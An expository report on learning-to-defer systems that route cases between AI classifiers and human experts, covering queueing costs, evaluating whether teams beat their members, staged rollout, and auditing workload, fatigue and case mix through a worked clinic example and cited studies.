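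A maximum of 200 without a minimum allows the allocation in the third row, because the router can give Dr G only 80 cases and return the surplus to the classifier. Using maximums instead of exact shares in DeCCaF's formula therefore yields 42 more correct diagnoses a day. A minimum share makes sense only if the expert can handle the additional cases or if the clinic is willing to accept fewer correct diagnoses to gather new evidence about that expert.

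According to Wu and colleagues, fixed shares between two deciders lose no accuracy if each decider's share is large enough to cover all the cases on which that decider is better. Dr R is better on 80% of the deferred cases, so giving Dr R a smaller share loses accuracy. If the clinic deferred 200 rashes and 200 growths, even shares would lose no accuracy.

Training Dr G helps by making the two domains overlap, but only if Dr G becomes more accurate on rashes than the classifier. At 60% accuracy, Dr G would add nothing, while at 80% the clinic would gain 24 correct diagnoses a day over using the classifier. A second doctor with Dr R's skills would add 42.

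### Waiting for a specialist

Even an expert who has enough time for all the day's cases can have a queue, because cases arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. Suppose each doctor can now read 350 cases in an eight-hour day. In the simplest standard model of a queue, in which arrivals and reading times vary at random, the average time from a case's arrival to its diagnosis is

$$\frac{480}{\text{capacity per day} - \text{arrivals per day}} \text{ minutes}.$$

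For Dr R, this is 480/(350 − 320), or 16 minutes. For Dr G, it is 480/(350 − 80), or just under 2 minutes, most of which is spent reading the case. The formula assumes that the queue has been running for a long time and that unfinished cases carry over to the next morning, so waits would be shorter in a clinic that started each day with no backlog.

The wait grows very quickly as an expert nears capacity. Another 20 rashes a day would triple Dr R's average to 48 minutes. Each new case also delays the ones behind it. One more rash a day would add more than three hours to the combined time of all Dr R's patients, with only about 17 minutes of that due to the additional patient's own time. One more growth a day would add about two minutes to the combined time of Dr G's patients. A fixed threshold for deferring does not account for this difference.

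*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) criticizes the fixed thresholds that are typical on social platforms. The numbers of posts and available reviewers fluctuate, so a fixed threshold sends too many posts for review at busy times and too few at quiet ones. The paper cites figures from Facebook, which had about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023.

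The rule compares two losses. The first is the harm the platform can expect if no person reviews the post. This is the expected harm per period from keeping or removing the post, whichever is less, multiplied by the number of periods in which people will view it. The second is the delay to other posts, estimated from the number of similar posts already in the queue. The rule sends the post for review if the first loss, after weighting, is larger than the second.

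Lykouris and Weng prove that their rule's average loss, relative to a benchmark with the same review capacity, grows at most with the square root of the longest time a post stays in view. Using only the classifier or only people can lead to a loss that grows in direct proportion to that time. If posts stay in view four times as long, the limit for their rule doubles, while the loss from the simpler policies can quadruple.

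In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost of delay more exactly. In their system, a language model answers each question 20 times, uses the share of answers that agree as its confidence, and can pass the question to a queue of experts. An error costs *c<sub>e</sub>*, each referral has a fee, and each queued question adds a holding cost for every round it waits.

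The best policy defers a question when

$$c_e\,(1 - h) > M(b),$$

where *h* is the model's chance of being right at that level of confidence and *b* is the number of questions already in the queue. The left side is the expected cost of an error. The right side is the marginal cost of deferral, which is the fee plus the expected rise in all future costs from making the queue one question longer. Dividing by *c<sub>e</sub>* turns this into a threshold: defer if *h* is below 1 − *M*(*b*)/*c<sub>e</sub>*. The threshold falls as the queue grows.

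In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a referral and 0.03 for each round of waiting. If the experts could answer immediately, the system would defer any question on which the model was less than 75% likely to be right. But in each round a new question arrived and the experts had only a 35% chance of finishing one, so the threshold was at most about 69%, even when no questions were waiting.

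The system doesn't know *h* at first, and it learns whether the model was right only on the questions it defers. If the model is right by luck on early questions at one level of confidence, the system could stop deferring the questions that would correct its estimate, much as a good expert who is unlucky early on can stop receiving cases. To avoid this, the learning version of the rule assumes the lowest accuracy that is still plausible, so it defers more questions at levels with little evidence, unless the queue is too long.

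Saketos and colleagues measured how much more loss each rule incurred than the best policy for someone who already knows *h*. On 100,000 medical exam questions, their rule's excess loss was about 100, equivalent to 100 errors. The excess was about 7,600 for a learning rule that ignored the queue, and about 2,200 for a version of their own rule that used the average accuracy so far instead of the lowest plausible accuracy. With the same language model on school mathematics, where the model was right about 95% of the time and the queue was usually empty, the excess was 100 for their rule and 224 for the one that ignored the queue.

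As expected, the experts' speed mattered. When they had only a 20% chance of finishing a question in each round, the rules that ignored the queue kept it completely full in 41% to 56% of rounds. When the experts finished every question before the next one arrived, taking the queue into account did not help.

Both studies assume that the human experts are always right. Saketos and colleagues' simulated experts returned the correct answers from the datasets. With a single pool of such experts, the router has to decide only whether to defer. If the clinic applied the same assumption to Dr R and Dr G, the queues alone would determine who got each case, and rashes would go to Dr G whenever Dr G's queue was shorter.

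To suit the clinic, the left side would have to be the cost of an error multiplied by the difference between the doctor's chance of being right and the classifier's. Each doctor's queue would also need its own marginal cost. If the classifier has a 60% chance of being right about a rash, the difference is 0.35 for Dr R and −0.35 for Dr G, so Dr G should not get the rash however short the queue is. Once the marginal cost of another reading by Dr R exceeds 0.35 times the cost of an error, the rash should go back to the classifier. If 40 of the 320 rashes went back each day, Dr R's average time would fall from 16 minutes to about 7, and the clinic would make 14 more mistakes a day.

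## Testing whether the team beats its members

A clinic considering buying a routing system, or a regulator deciding whether to approve one, needs to know whether it does better than simpler arrangements. One test is complementarity, which means that the team beats its best single member. A team of specialists can pass this test even if the system has no skill in choosing between them.

### Five arrangements to compare

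Suppose the clinic's classifier is right on 95% of the 600 cases it keeps, half of which are rashes and half growths. As before, it would be right on 60% of the 320 deferred rashes and 40% of the 80 deferred growths. Each doctor is as accurate on easy cases as on difficult ones. A day's results are then:

| Arrangement | Deferred rashes right, of 320 | Deferred growths right, of 80 | All cases right, of 1,000 |
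|---|---|---|---|
| Dr R decides everything | 304 | 20 | 684 |
| The classifier decides everything | 192 | 32 | 794 |
| Each deferred case goes to a random doctor | 192 | 48 | 810 |
| Every deferred case goes to Dr R | 304 | 20 | 894 |
| An ideal router knows the class of each deferred case | 304 | 76 | 950 |

The best single member is the classifier, which gets 794 cases right. Sending every deferred case to Dr R gets 894 right, ten percentage points more, without choosing between the doctors case by case. A system therefore has to beat 894 to show that choosing between them helps. The ideal router gets 56 more cases right than that, so a buyer should ask how much of this gap the real router closes. A router that gets 900 right is nine percentage points better than random assignment but closes only 6/56, or 11%, of the gap.

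If the vendor picks the best expert as a baseline after seeing the test results, luck inflates that expert's score. Among ten experts who are each right 90% of the time, the luckiest will score about 94% on 100 cases. The vendor should use earlier records to pick the expert.

The classifier in the second row should be trained to work alone, because joint training can leave a classifier underfitted. It should also be as good as the one inside the system. In Bary and colleagues' comparison on skin-lesion images, one competing method trained its classifier for another 50 passes through the data, which raised the classifier's own accuracy by about 4% to 5%. Part of that method's success therefore came from a better classifier rather than better routing.

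Some studies use a more generous ideal router. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), which used wildlife camera photographs, the ideal router used information about whether the person's recorded answer to each photograph was right. It reached 99.4%, compared with 97.2% for the model and 96.1% for an individual person. This kind of ceiling counts lucky guesses. If two people toss coins to answer a yes-or-no question, at least one will be right 75% of the time, but no real router could reach 75% by choosing between them.

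### Results by class and by coverage

The table also shows how a good average can hide failure in one domain. If the clinic switches from using the classifier alone to sending every deferred case to Dr R, system accuracy rises from 79.4% to 89.4%. But accuracy on the difficult growths falls from 40% to 25%, and 12 more patients with growths get a wrong diagnosis every day. This drop may go unnoticed because accuracy on all growths, easy and difficult together, is still 80%. The vendor should therefore report accuracy for each class separately, both for all cases and for the deferred ones. Bary and colleagues' main results for seven kinds of skin lesion include only overall accuracy, which would not reveal a failure like this.

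Each figure also needs an interval. If the ideal router gets 950 of 1,000 cases right in a one-day test, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 93% to 96%. For the growths, 76 right out of 80 gives 88% to 98%. If only ten of those growths are G2 and the clinic gets nine right, the interval is 60% to 98%, which is too wide to be of much use to a regulator. The test has to run longer or draw extra G2 cases from the archive.

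Two arrangements are easier to compare if both decide the same cases, because then only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong matter. Suppose the router that gets 900 right is right on 23 cases that Dr R gets wrong and wrong on 17 that Dr R gets right. Forty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 43% of the time, so one day's test doesn't show that the router helps.

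Accuracy also means little without coverage, the share of cases the classifier decides itself. With one of the classifiers that Bary and colleagues tried on skin lesions, their method was 89.6% accurate and deferred 39% of cases, while the best competing method was 89.2% accurate and deferred 15%. On the everyday photographs of CIFAR10-H, all the competing methods deferred every case. A buyer should see accuracy at several levels of coverage and decide how many consultations an extra percentage point of accuracy is worth. Bondi and colleagues accepted lower accuracy in order to defer only 1% of images. They estimated that this would cut the time people spent on labelling from 302 hours a month to about 3.

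Whoever sets the level of coverage should use different cases from those in the final test. Otherwise the level will partly reflect luck, as does the choice of an expert in hindsight.

### What simulated experts leave out

Simulated experts usually make routing look better than it would be with real people, partly because their strengths are so sharply divided between domains. If Dr R were right on 85% of rashes and 60% of growths, and Dr G the reverse, the ideal router would get only 20 more cases right per day than sending everything to Dr R, instead of 56 more.

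Simulations also tend to draw each expert's mistakes at random within a class, so cases that confuse the classifier are no harder for the simulated expert. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, though, people who did not see the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar pattern when people checked facts. Majority votes were right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of those about which the AI was least confident. A simulation that applied the 80.6% figure to deferred cases would have overstated the accuracy of the votes on them by about nine points.

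Real people's accuracy also changes over time. In Jain and colleagues' study, the average rating by people working without help was right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, after many of them had practised. Tiredness can lower accuracy. If Dr R's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% after the 200th rash of the day, the clinic would get 12 fewer correct diagnoses on the remaining 120. A simulation that kept Dr R's accuracy fixed would not show this loss.

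### Datasets with several real annotators

A few datasets avoid some of these problems by recording many people's answers to the same cases. They can show whether people make mistakes on the same cases and how much they differ in overall skill. The people who labeled CIFAR10-H averaged 94.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. With 200 pictures each, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

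These data are much less useful for finding specialists, because with about 20 pictures per person in each class, luck alone produces a spread of about five points. The medical collections Chaoyang and MiceBone have professional annotators, but only three and eight, respectively.

Real answers are also scarce in training. To train the competing methods on CIFAR10-H, Bary and colleagues generated the missing answers from the annotators' confusion matrices, so a simulated annotator is as likely to mislabel a clear picture of a cat as a blurred one. They had no human answers for the skin lesions, so they simulated nine experts with accuracies from 14%, which is chance level for seven classes, to 80%.

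Even a complete set of real answers would not show how people behave when a router sends them cases. People gave those answers while working through a set of pictures, with no sign that some were difficult for a machine.

### Replaying radiologists' decisions

Past experiments with people and AI working together give good reason to test whether a team beats its members. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. According to MIT Sloan's summary, they did better on tasks at which people outperform AI. Deferral is meant to create this condition by giving people the cases on which they are better. But the average covers many kinds of task and system, so it doesn't show whether a particular deferral system works.

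CoDoC is a well-known attempt to do this in medicine. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed it to work with a diagnostic model that nobody can retrain. The only thing it needs from the model is a confidence score. From past cases, it estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. It defers to the clinicians at the scores where they have the advantage. Few patients in the data have cancer, so CoDoC smooths these estimates to avoid fitting chance patterns.

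The researchers tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, which they had set aside for the final evaluation. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The clinicians' decisions came from the normal British procedure, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third opinion can settle disagreements.

| Arrangement | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
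|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In the last row, CoDoC beats the readers and the model on both measures. About 200 fewer women would have had a false alarm than with two readers, a reduction of about a fifth, although the paper's summary gives the figure as 25%. The summary also reports 66% less work for clinicians.

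In the third row, CoDoC would have found about 14 more cancers than the two readers but raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the second figure as "non-inferior" because they had set a margin of five percentage points, which in this test would be almost 1,300 women. A regulator should consider the size of that margin before accepting the term.

The gain also depended on the AI system. In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC helped with three of five commercial systems, and the researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the other two.

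The mammogram test replayed decisions that radiologists had made years earlier, when they read every case. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical". With CoDoC in use, the radiologists would see fewer mammograms and a larger share of difficult ones, which could change how they read. CoDoC also defers to the whole clinical procedure, so the test didn't measure how well a system can choose the right radiologist.

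### When people know that the model deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested whether the way a system hands over a case affects the answer. They asked 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The model had deferred all 80. Every participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

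Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the note alone. The researchers suggest that the note made people concentrate harder. Across all conditions, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the prediction appeared without the note, it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the model got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it got right.

The size of that harm depends on the photographs, which the experimenters chose so that the model was right on exactly half. At the experiment's rates of gain and loss, showing the prediction would help if the model were right more than 63% of the time. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred in the test data, so the average loss on those images would be less than a point.

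Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) report a more worrying result in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, which could have any combination of three causes. Each clinician decided three cases without AI, then six with it. Three of those six involved misleading predictions. One group saw a prediction for every cause. For the other group, the system withheld the misleading predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

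The table gives the results for the causes on which the AI's prediction was misleading.

| What clinicians saw | Treatment decisions right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The misleading prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant change, while accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which was not significant. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the cause was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The unaided cases always came first, so the order of the cases could also explain part of the change. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in their work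 and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference.

Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so their study measures how clinicians respond to deferral, not how well a system can choose when to defer. They object that most evaluations assume people will decide a deferred case as they would have without AI. If a deferral message made Dr G miss another 11% of growths, the clinic would miss about nine more a day, and a test that reused old decisions would not detect them.

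The two studies support different conclusions, and neither involved a choice between specialists, which could itself affect people's answers. When Dr G receives a case, Dr G can infer that the router predicted a growth. That might help with real growths, but it could also make Dr G more likely to call a misrouted rash a growth. A clinic can measure these effects only by testing its own doctors with the messages it intends to use.

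### Sharing the rating of AI output

The same questions arise when people check what an AI system has written. *Amplified oversight* means using AI to help people supervise AI, including AI that surpasses them at the task. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied it with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's chatbot. Trained raters had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

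An AI rater searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict. The system used the AI's answer if its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used the majority vote of several people.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences and the combination on 89.3%, a significant difference. People decided only 280 sentences and were right on 71.3% of them. The AI would have been right on 60.5% of the same sentences, and this difference accounts for the whole gain of about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used for the test, which probably inflated the measured gain somewhat. They acknowledge this limitation.

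They then tried nine ways of giving people AI help on these difficult sentences. Only showing the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy significantly. When people saw both the reasoning and the verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong.

In a further round, raters who saw the quotations reached a combined accuracy of 91.3%. But many of them had already taken part in earlier rounds, and practice may explain much of the improvement. In a later round, experienced raters without help reached a combined accuracy of 90.3%, and the quotations made no significant difference. Showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered the accuracy of individual ratings on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

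This study drew all its human raters from one general online pool and did not distinguish them by domain. The system chose only between the AI and people. To test specialist raters on this task, researchers would have to sort the sentences by subject and measure each rater's accuracy on each subject. They should then compare the chosen specialist with a vote of several raters not selected by subject. In the first round, voting alone raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, so a single specialist would have to exceed 80.6% to justify the extra work of routing.

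### Introducing the system in stages

Tests on old cases can't show how the clinic's doctors will react to the router, so the clinic should introduce it gradually. In the first stage, *silent running*, the router processes each day's cases but nobody acts on its choices. Once the diagnoses are confirmed, the clinic can count how many growths would have gone to Dr R and check whether either doctor would have received too many cases. Even if overall accuracy would improve, the clinic should stop at this stage if the router would send either doctor more cases than they can handle, or if the expected accuracy on rashes or growths is lower than under the present arrangement.

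The second stage is a limited trial in which the clinic uses the router on randomly chosen days and works as before on the others. The doctors now know when the classifier has deferred, so the trial can detect the kind of change that Jabbour and colleagues found. The clinic could stop the trial if the doctors misdiagnose ten or more of a day's 80 deferred growths. If their accuracy is 95%, this will happen by chance about once in 150 days. If it has fallen to 84%, the chance of stopping on any given day is more than 80%.

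The rule works only if the clinic learns the true diagnoses soon. Biopsies can diagnose many growths within days, but a patient the clinic wrongly sends home may not return for months. Dvijotham and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to establish which women had cancer. During the trial, a second doctor competent in the domain should therefore re-read a random sample of the cases the first doctor judged harmless.

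Once the router is in daily use, the quickest way to spot a problem is to count the cases sent to each doctor, because the clinic can do this without knowing any diagnoses. Dr G normally gets about 80 of the 400 cases deferred each day. If the mix of patients is stable, Dr G would get fewer than 60 by chance on only about one day in 200, so if the count falls that low, the clinic should pause the router and check where the growths are going. If 40 of them are going to Dr R, the clinic is making 28 extra mistakes a day.

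Even if each doctor receives the usual share of cases, they may be the wrong cases, so the clinic should keep re-reading a random sample and calculate accuracy for each class every month. It should also repeat the comparison with the classifier alone, since both the doctors and the classifier may change. If accuracy in one domain falls below the level that justified the rollout, the clinic should stop routing cases in that domain. When Dr G is away, growths should go to the classifier rather than Dr R.

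## Auditing the load and the errors that fall on each expert

A routing system can meet every accuracy target for its patients and still give one doctor twice the hours of another, or most of the dangerous mistakes. To see this, the clinic needs an audit table with a row for each expert. Suppose nobody has set a workload limit and the router always picks the right doctor. A rash takes a minute and a half to read and a growth takes three minutes. The clinic counts a wrong diagnosis of a growth as five times as serious as a wrong diagnosis of a rash. One day's table is then:

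| Expert | Cases | Workload share | Reading time | Case mix | Errors | Errors weighted by gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr R | 320 | 80% | 8 hours | Rashes, a tenth of them already treated with a cream | 16 | 16 |
| Dr G | 80 | 20% | 4 hours | Growths | 4 | 20 |

Both doctors are right on 95% of their cases. Dr R makes four times as many errors only because Dr R gets four times as many cases, so anyone comparing their skill should use error rates. The number of errors still matters to the doctors, who bear the consequences of each one.

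The workload share understates what Dr G does, because 20% of the cases take up a third of the reading time, so the clinic should record time directly. Relative value units, a standard measure of radiologists' output, are a poor substitute because they ignore how many images a scan contains, as *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours* (2025) points out. However, time per case is hard to interpret. In a survey of lung-screening staff, *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals* (2026) found that people with more CT examinations a week spent less time on each participant, which could mean efficiency or haste. Slow reading doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Imaging Technology News (2023) describes a study of brain and spine scans in which errors were more common after longer readings, probably because difficult scans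 take longer.

When errors are weighted by gravity, Dr G's total is higher than Dr R's at any weight above four, so the clinic should agree on the weight before it sees the totals. Grading each error separately is more exact than giving every error in a class the same weight. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), consultants found 144 discrepancies in 993 scans. They graded 18 as major, 38 as significant and 88 as minor, and only the 56 major and significant ones affected how to treat the patient.

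Weighting errors by their seriousness matters most when one kind is common but minor. In one of Alves and colleagues' fraud scenarios, the simulated analysts wrongly rejected honest applicants in 25.0% of reviews and missed frauds in 1.9%. The wrongful rejections, or false alarms, made up 93% of the errors. But a missed fraud carried the weight of about 17.5 false alarms, so missed frauds made up 57% of the weighted total.

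### When one doctor gets the harder cases

As before, Dr R is right on 59% of treated rashes and 99% of the rest. Suppose the router starts sending Dr R harder cases, so that 88 of the 320 rashes are treated ones instead of 32. Dr R's accuracy falls to 88% and the errors rise from 16 to about 38, although Dr R's skill hasn't changed. Dr G, still at 95%, now looks like the better doctor.

*Case-mix adjustment* compares the errors a doctor made with the number to expect from that selection of cases. The clinic divides the cases into groups of similar difficulty. If *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of cases in group *g* and *e<sub>g</sub>* is the usual error rate in that group,

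$$\text{expected errors} = \sum_g n_g\, e_g.$$

For the harder selection, this gives 88 × 0.41 + 232 × 0.01, or about 38 expected errors. The ratio of observed to expected errors is 1, so there is no sign that Dr R has become less accurate. Without the adjustment, the clinic would expect 16 errors and get a ratio of 2.4.

The clinic should estimate the error rates from a random sample, because the cases the router chooses for a doctor may be unusually hard or easy even within a group. A random sample of 400 rashes would contain about 40 treated ones. If Dr R got 24 of those right, the 95% Wilson interval for accuracy would run from 45% to 74%. The expected errors on 88 treated rashes could then range from 23 to 49, which is too wide a range for judging anyone's work. Picking 400 treated rashes at random from the archive would narrow the interval to about five points on either side.

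The adjustment covers only recorded differences. If unrecorded severe inflammation makes some treated rashes even harder, and the router sends those to Dr R, the ratio will rise above 1 through no fault of Dr R's. Assigning some cases at random avoids this, because who gets them cannot depend on how hard they are.

Random checks can be part of normal work. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, describe an American hospital where a computer picks three random scans for each neuroradiologist on duty to review and score. If the score indicates an error, two more neuroradiologists or the whole division reviews the scan.

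### Appraisal and pay

Alves and colleagues warn that routing could distort routine performance reviews. When cases reach a team at random, everyone's record covers a similar mix of cases. A router may send the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, making that analyst's record worse and colleagues' records better.

Suppose the clinic hires Dr S, who also reads rashes but is right on 97% of untreated ones and 40% of treated ones. Dr R and Dr S each take 160 of the 320 harder rashes. Sending all the treated ones to Dr R maximizes the number of correct diagnoses, because Dr R is 19 points better than Dr S on those but only two points better on the rest.

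| | Dr R | Dr S |
|---|---|---|
| Treated rashes | 88 | 0 |
| Untreated rashes | 72 | 160 |
| Errors | 37 | 5 |
| Accuracy on the cases received | 77% | 97% |
| Accuracy on a random sample with one treated rash in ten | 95% | 91% |

Dr S is the weaker doctor but has a record 20 points better than Dr R's. Adjusting for case mix corrects the comparison, because a doctor with Dr S's error rates would have made about 55 errors on Dr R's cases, while Dr R made 37.

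Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every expert some randomly selected cases. For specialists like Dr R and Dr G, these cases should come from the expert's own domain, because a specialist's score on a random draw from all deferred cases would mostly reflect the mix of cases drawn.

Nguyen and colleagues accept uneven shares of work in crowd-sourcing, where people earn in proportion to their work, but point out that in fields with fixed salaries, such as radiology, more accurate experts get more work for the same money. In the clinic, Dr R is no more accurate than Dr G and works twice the hours only because most of the deferred cases are rashes. Equal salaries would leave Dr R's extra four hours unpaid. Payment per case would give Dr R four times Dr G's income for twice the hours, and could also encourage haste. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) describes growing pressure on radiologists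 to bill for more work to maintain their income as fees decline.

But uneven shares need not be unfair. A doctor who has spent years studying rashes expects to read rashes, and is unlikely to want half of Dr G's growth cases just to equalise the load. Patients benefit from specialisation too. Ivanovic and colleagues cite research in which subspecialists' readings, compared with those of more general radiologists, changed patients' care in up to 41% of cases. Their department encourages radiologists to divide work by seniority and by experience with particular scans.

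The clinic could agree on the division in advance and pay Dr R for the longer day. The audit should then compare each doctor's hours and case mix with what that doctor accepted, not with an equal split. If Dr R agreed to the work when a tenth of the rashes had been treated, the clinic should ask again if that share rises above a quarter.

### Reading volume and fatigue

Specialists can accept more cases than they can read safely. Ivanovic and colleagues counted 643 errors that their department found in neuroradiologists' scan reports from 2014 to 2020, or 2.36 per 1,000 scans. The rate was 1.34 on shifts of up to 19 scans and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. They call the second rate "226% higher", but it is 2.26 times the first, or 126% higher. They also say that limiting shifts to 19 scans could reduce the error rate by 57%, but their figures imply 43%.

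When an expert's error rate rises with workload, total errors grow faster than the workload. At these rates, a neuroradiologist who reads 80 scans in a shift has about four times the workload of a colleague who reads 19, but nearly ten times as many detected errors.

The neuroradiologists read similar mixes of cases, so differences between their specialities are unlikely to explain the result. But the study did not adjust for the difficulty of the scans or the length of the shift, and it detected only a fraction of all errors. It also used the cutoffs that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences. The study in Imaging Technology News used a stronger comparison, matching each scan that had an error with up to two error-free scans of the same type by the same radiologist. Errors were still associated with busier shifts (odds ratio 1.27) and weekend work (odds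 ratio 1.69).

The length and timing of shifts may also affect errors. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (2025) summarises research in which radiologists' errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. It also reports serious discrepancies in 0.15% of daytime MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels, compared with 0.23% overnight. Enough rest may prevent this rise. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025), junior radiologists' emergency reports needed correction slightly less often at night than by day, although the difference was not significant. The hospital gave them 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours afterwards. They also worked more slowly at night, at about 20 reports an hour rather than 26.

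The largest study of fatigue, *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* by Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, found no loss of accuracy over a session. It followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they detected did not change significantly as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

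These readers chose their own pace and breaks, so they could stop when tired. Taylor Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose how long their sessions last. A router that fills Dr R's queue with 320 rashes a day removes much of that freedom, so the English result does not show that Dr R's day is safe.

Experiments can also give a different picture from clinical practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% to 71.7% between early and late morning. In the English data, specificity rose as the readers worked. Taylor Phillips and colleagues note that people in experiments know no real cancer is at stake, which could affect how they read.

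Some routers try to adapt to tiredness. Mou and colleagues give the router the most recent known outcome of a case the expert decided. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead count how many cases the expert has received and assume that accuracy rises and then falls as that number grows. One of their example experts starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and eventually declines towards 50%. Both methods beat routers that assumed constant accuracy, but both sets of tests used simulated experts.

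Mou and colleagues based some of these simulations on real annotators of the CIFAR10-H photographs. They identified nine people whose accuracy dropped by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions. With only 100 pictures in each half, a person who is right 90% of the time has roughly a 1% chance of such a drop by luck. Among 2,571 annotators, luck could easily produce several such drops, so the nine drops are weak evidence of fatigue.

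Counting cases is more practical for the clinic because biopsy results arrive days too late to show whether Dr R is tired this afternoon. The audit could record accuracy by hour and by the number of cases already read, using randomly assigned cases so that the effect of harder afternoon cases is not mistaken for fatigue. If accuracy falls after a certain number of cases, the clinic can set that number as the maximum. A later section covers whether an employer is legally liable for overwork.

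### What remains when the AI takes the easy cases

Deferral also makes a doctor's remaining cases less typical. In the English screening data, about 0.8% of women had a cancer detected at screening. If an AI system correctly cleared 60% of all the women and left the rest to people, about 2% of the remaining women would have a detectable cancer.

*Radiologist burnout* argues that reading many normal scans helps radiologists recalibrate and remember normal anatomy. Removing those scans could therefore make them worse at recognising it. The fall in false alarms during long reading sessions in England fits this idea but does not prove it, because those readers never worked with the normal cases removed.

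Taylor Phillips and colleagues explain the fall differently. They use a model in which people who search for something rare spend less time looking and require stronger evidence before reporting it. They suggest that both changes also happen as a session goes on. If the model is right, a higher share of cancers should make readers search longer and recall women more readily, which could mean fewer missed cancers but more false alarms. Measuring which effect is larger would require readers to work with and without AI triage and to read some of the same cases both ways.

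Deferral also saves less time when the cases left for the experts are the harder ones. Suppose 600 simple scans take half a minute each to read and 400 difficult ones take two minutes each. An AI system that decides all the simple scans removes 60% of the cases but only 27% of the reading time. If the hospital then raises its radiologists' daily quota in proportion to the cases removed, they will have far more work than before.

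### Repeated exposure to distressing material

The mix of cases can itself harm content moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of about 200 moderators at one international company. About 29% saw material every day that they found distressing, and 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress. On a 40-point scale of distress, moderators with daily exposure scored 4.5 points higher than those with weekly or monthly exposure and 4.7 points higher than those with less frequent exposure. On a measure of secondary trauma that runs from 17 to 85, the differences were 8.7 and 8.9 points.

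Nearly all the difference in distress is therefore between people exposed daily and everyone else. A router that assigns posts by language or topic could send all suspected child abuse material to one specialist, raising that person's exposure from weekly to daily while a colleague's drops from weekly to almost never. If the survey differences are causal, the specialist's distress would rise by about 4.5 points and the colleague's would fall by only 0.2.

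The survey cannot establish cause and effect, because it measured everyone only once. Moderators who were already distressed may have found more of the material distressing. Spence and DeMarco also did not compare moderators by language or by the topics assigned to them.

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators in a resilience programme at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. On a scale from 10 to 50, their average secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout became slightly but significantly worse. The researchers worked for TaskUs, and the study had no comparison group without the programme.

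Only 131 people had a third stress measurement. Their average had started at 20.2, compared with about 21.8 for the other 180, so the stable average partly reflects who remained in the data. People who left because of the material would be missing from the final average. Among the 131, stress rose by about one point, although the change was not significant.

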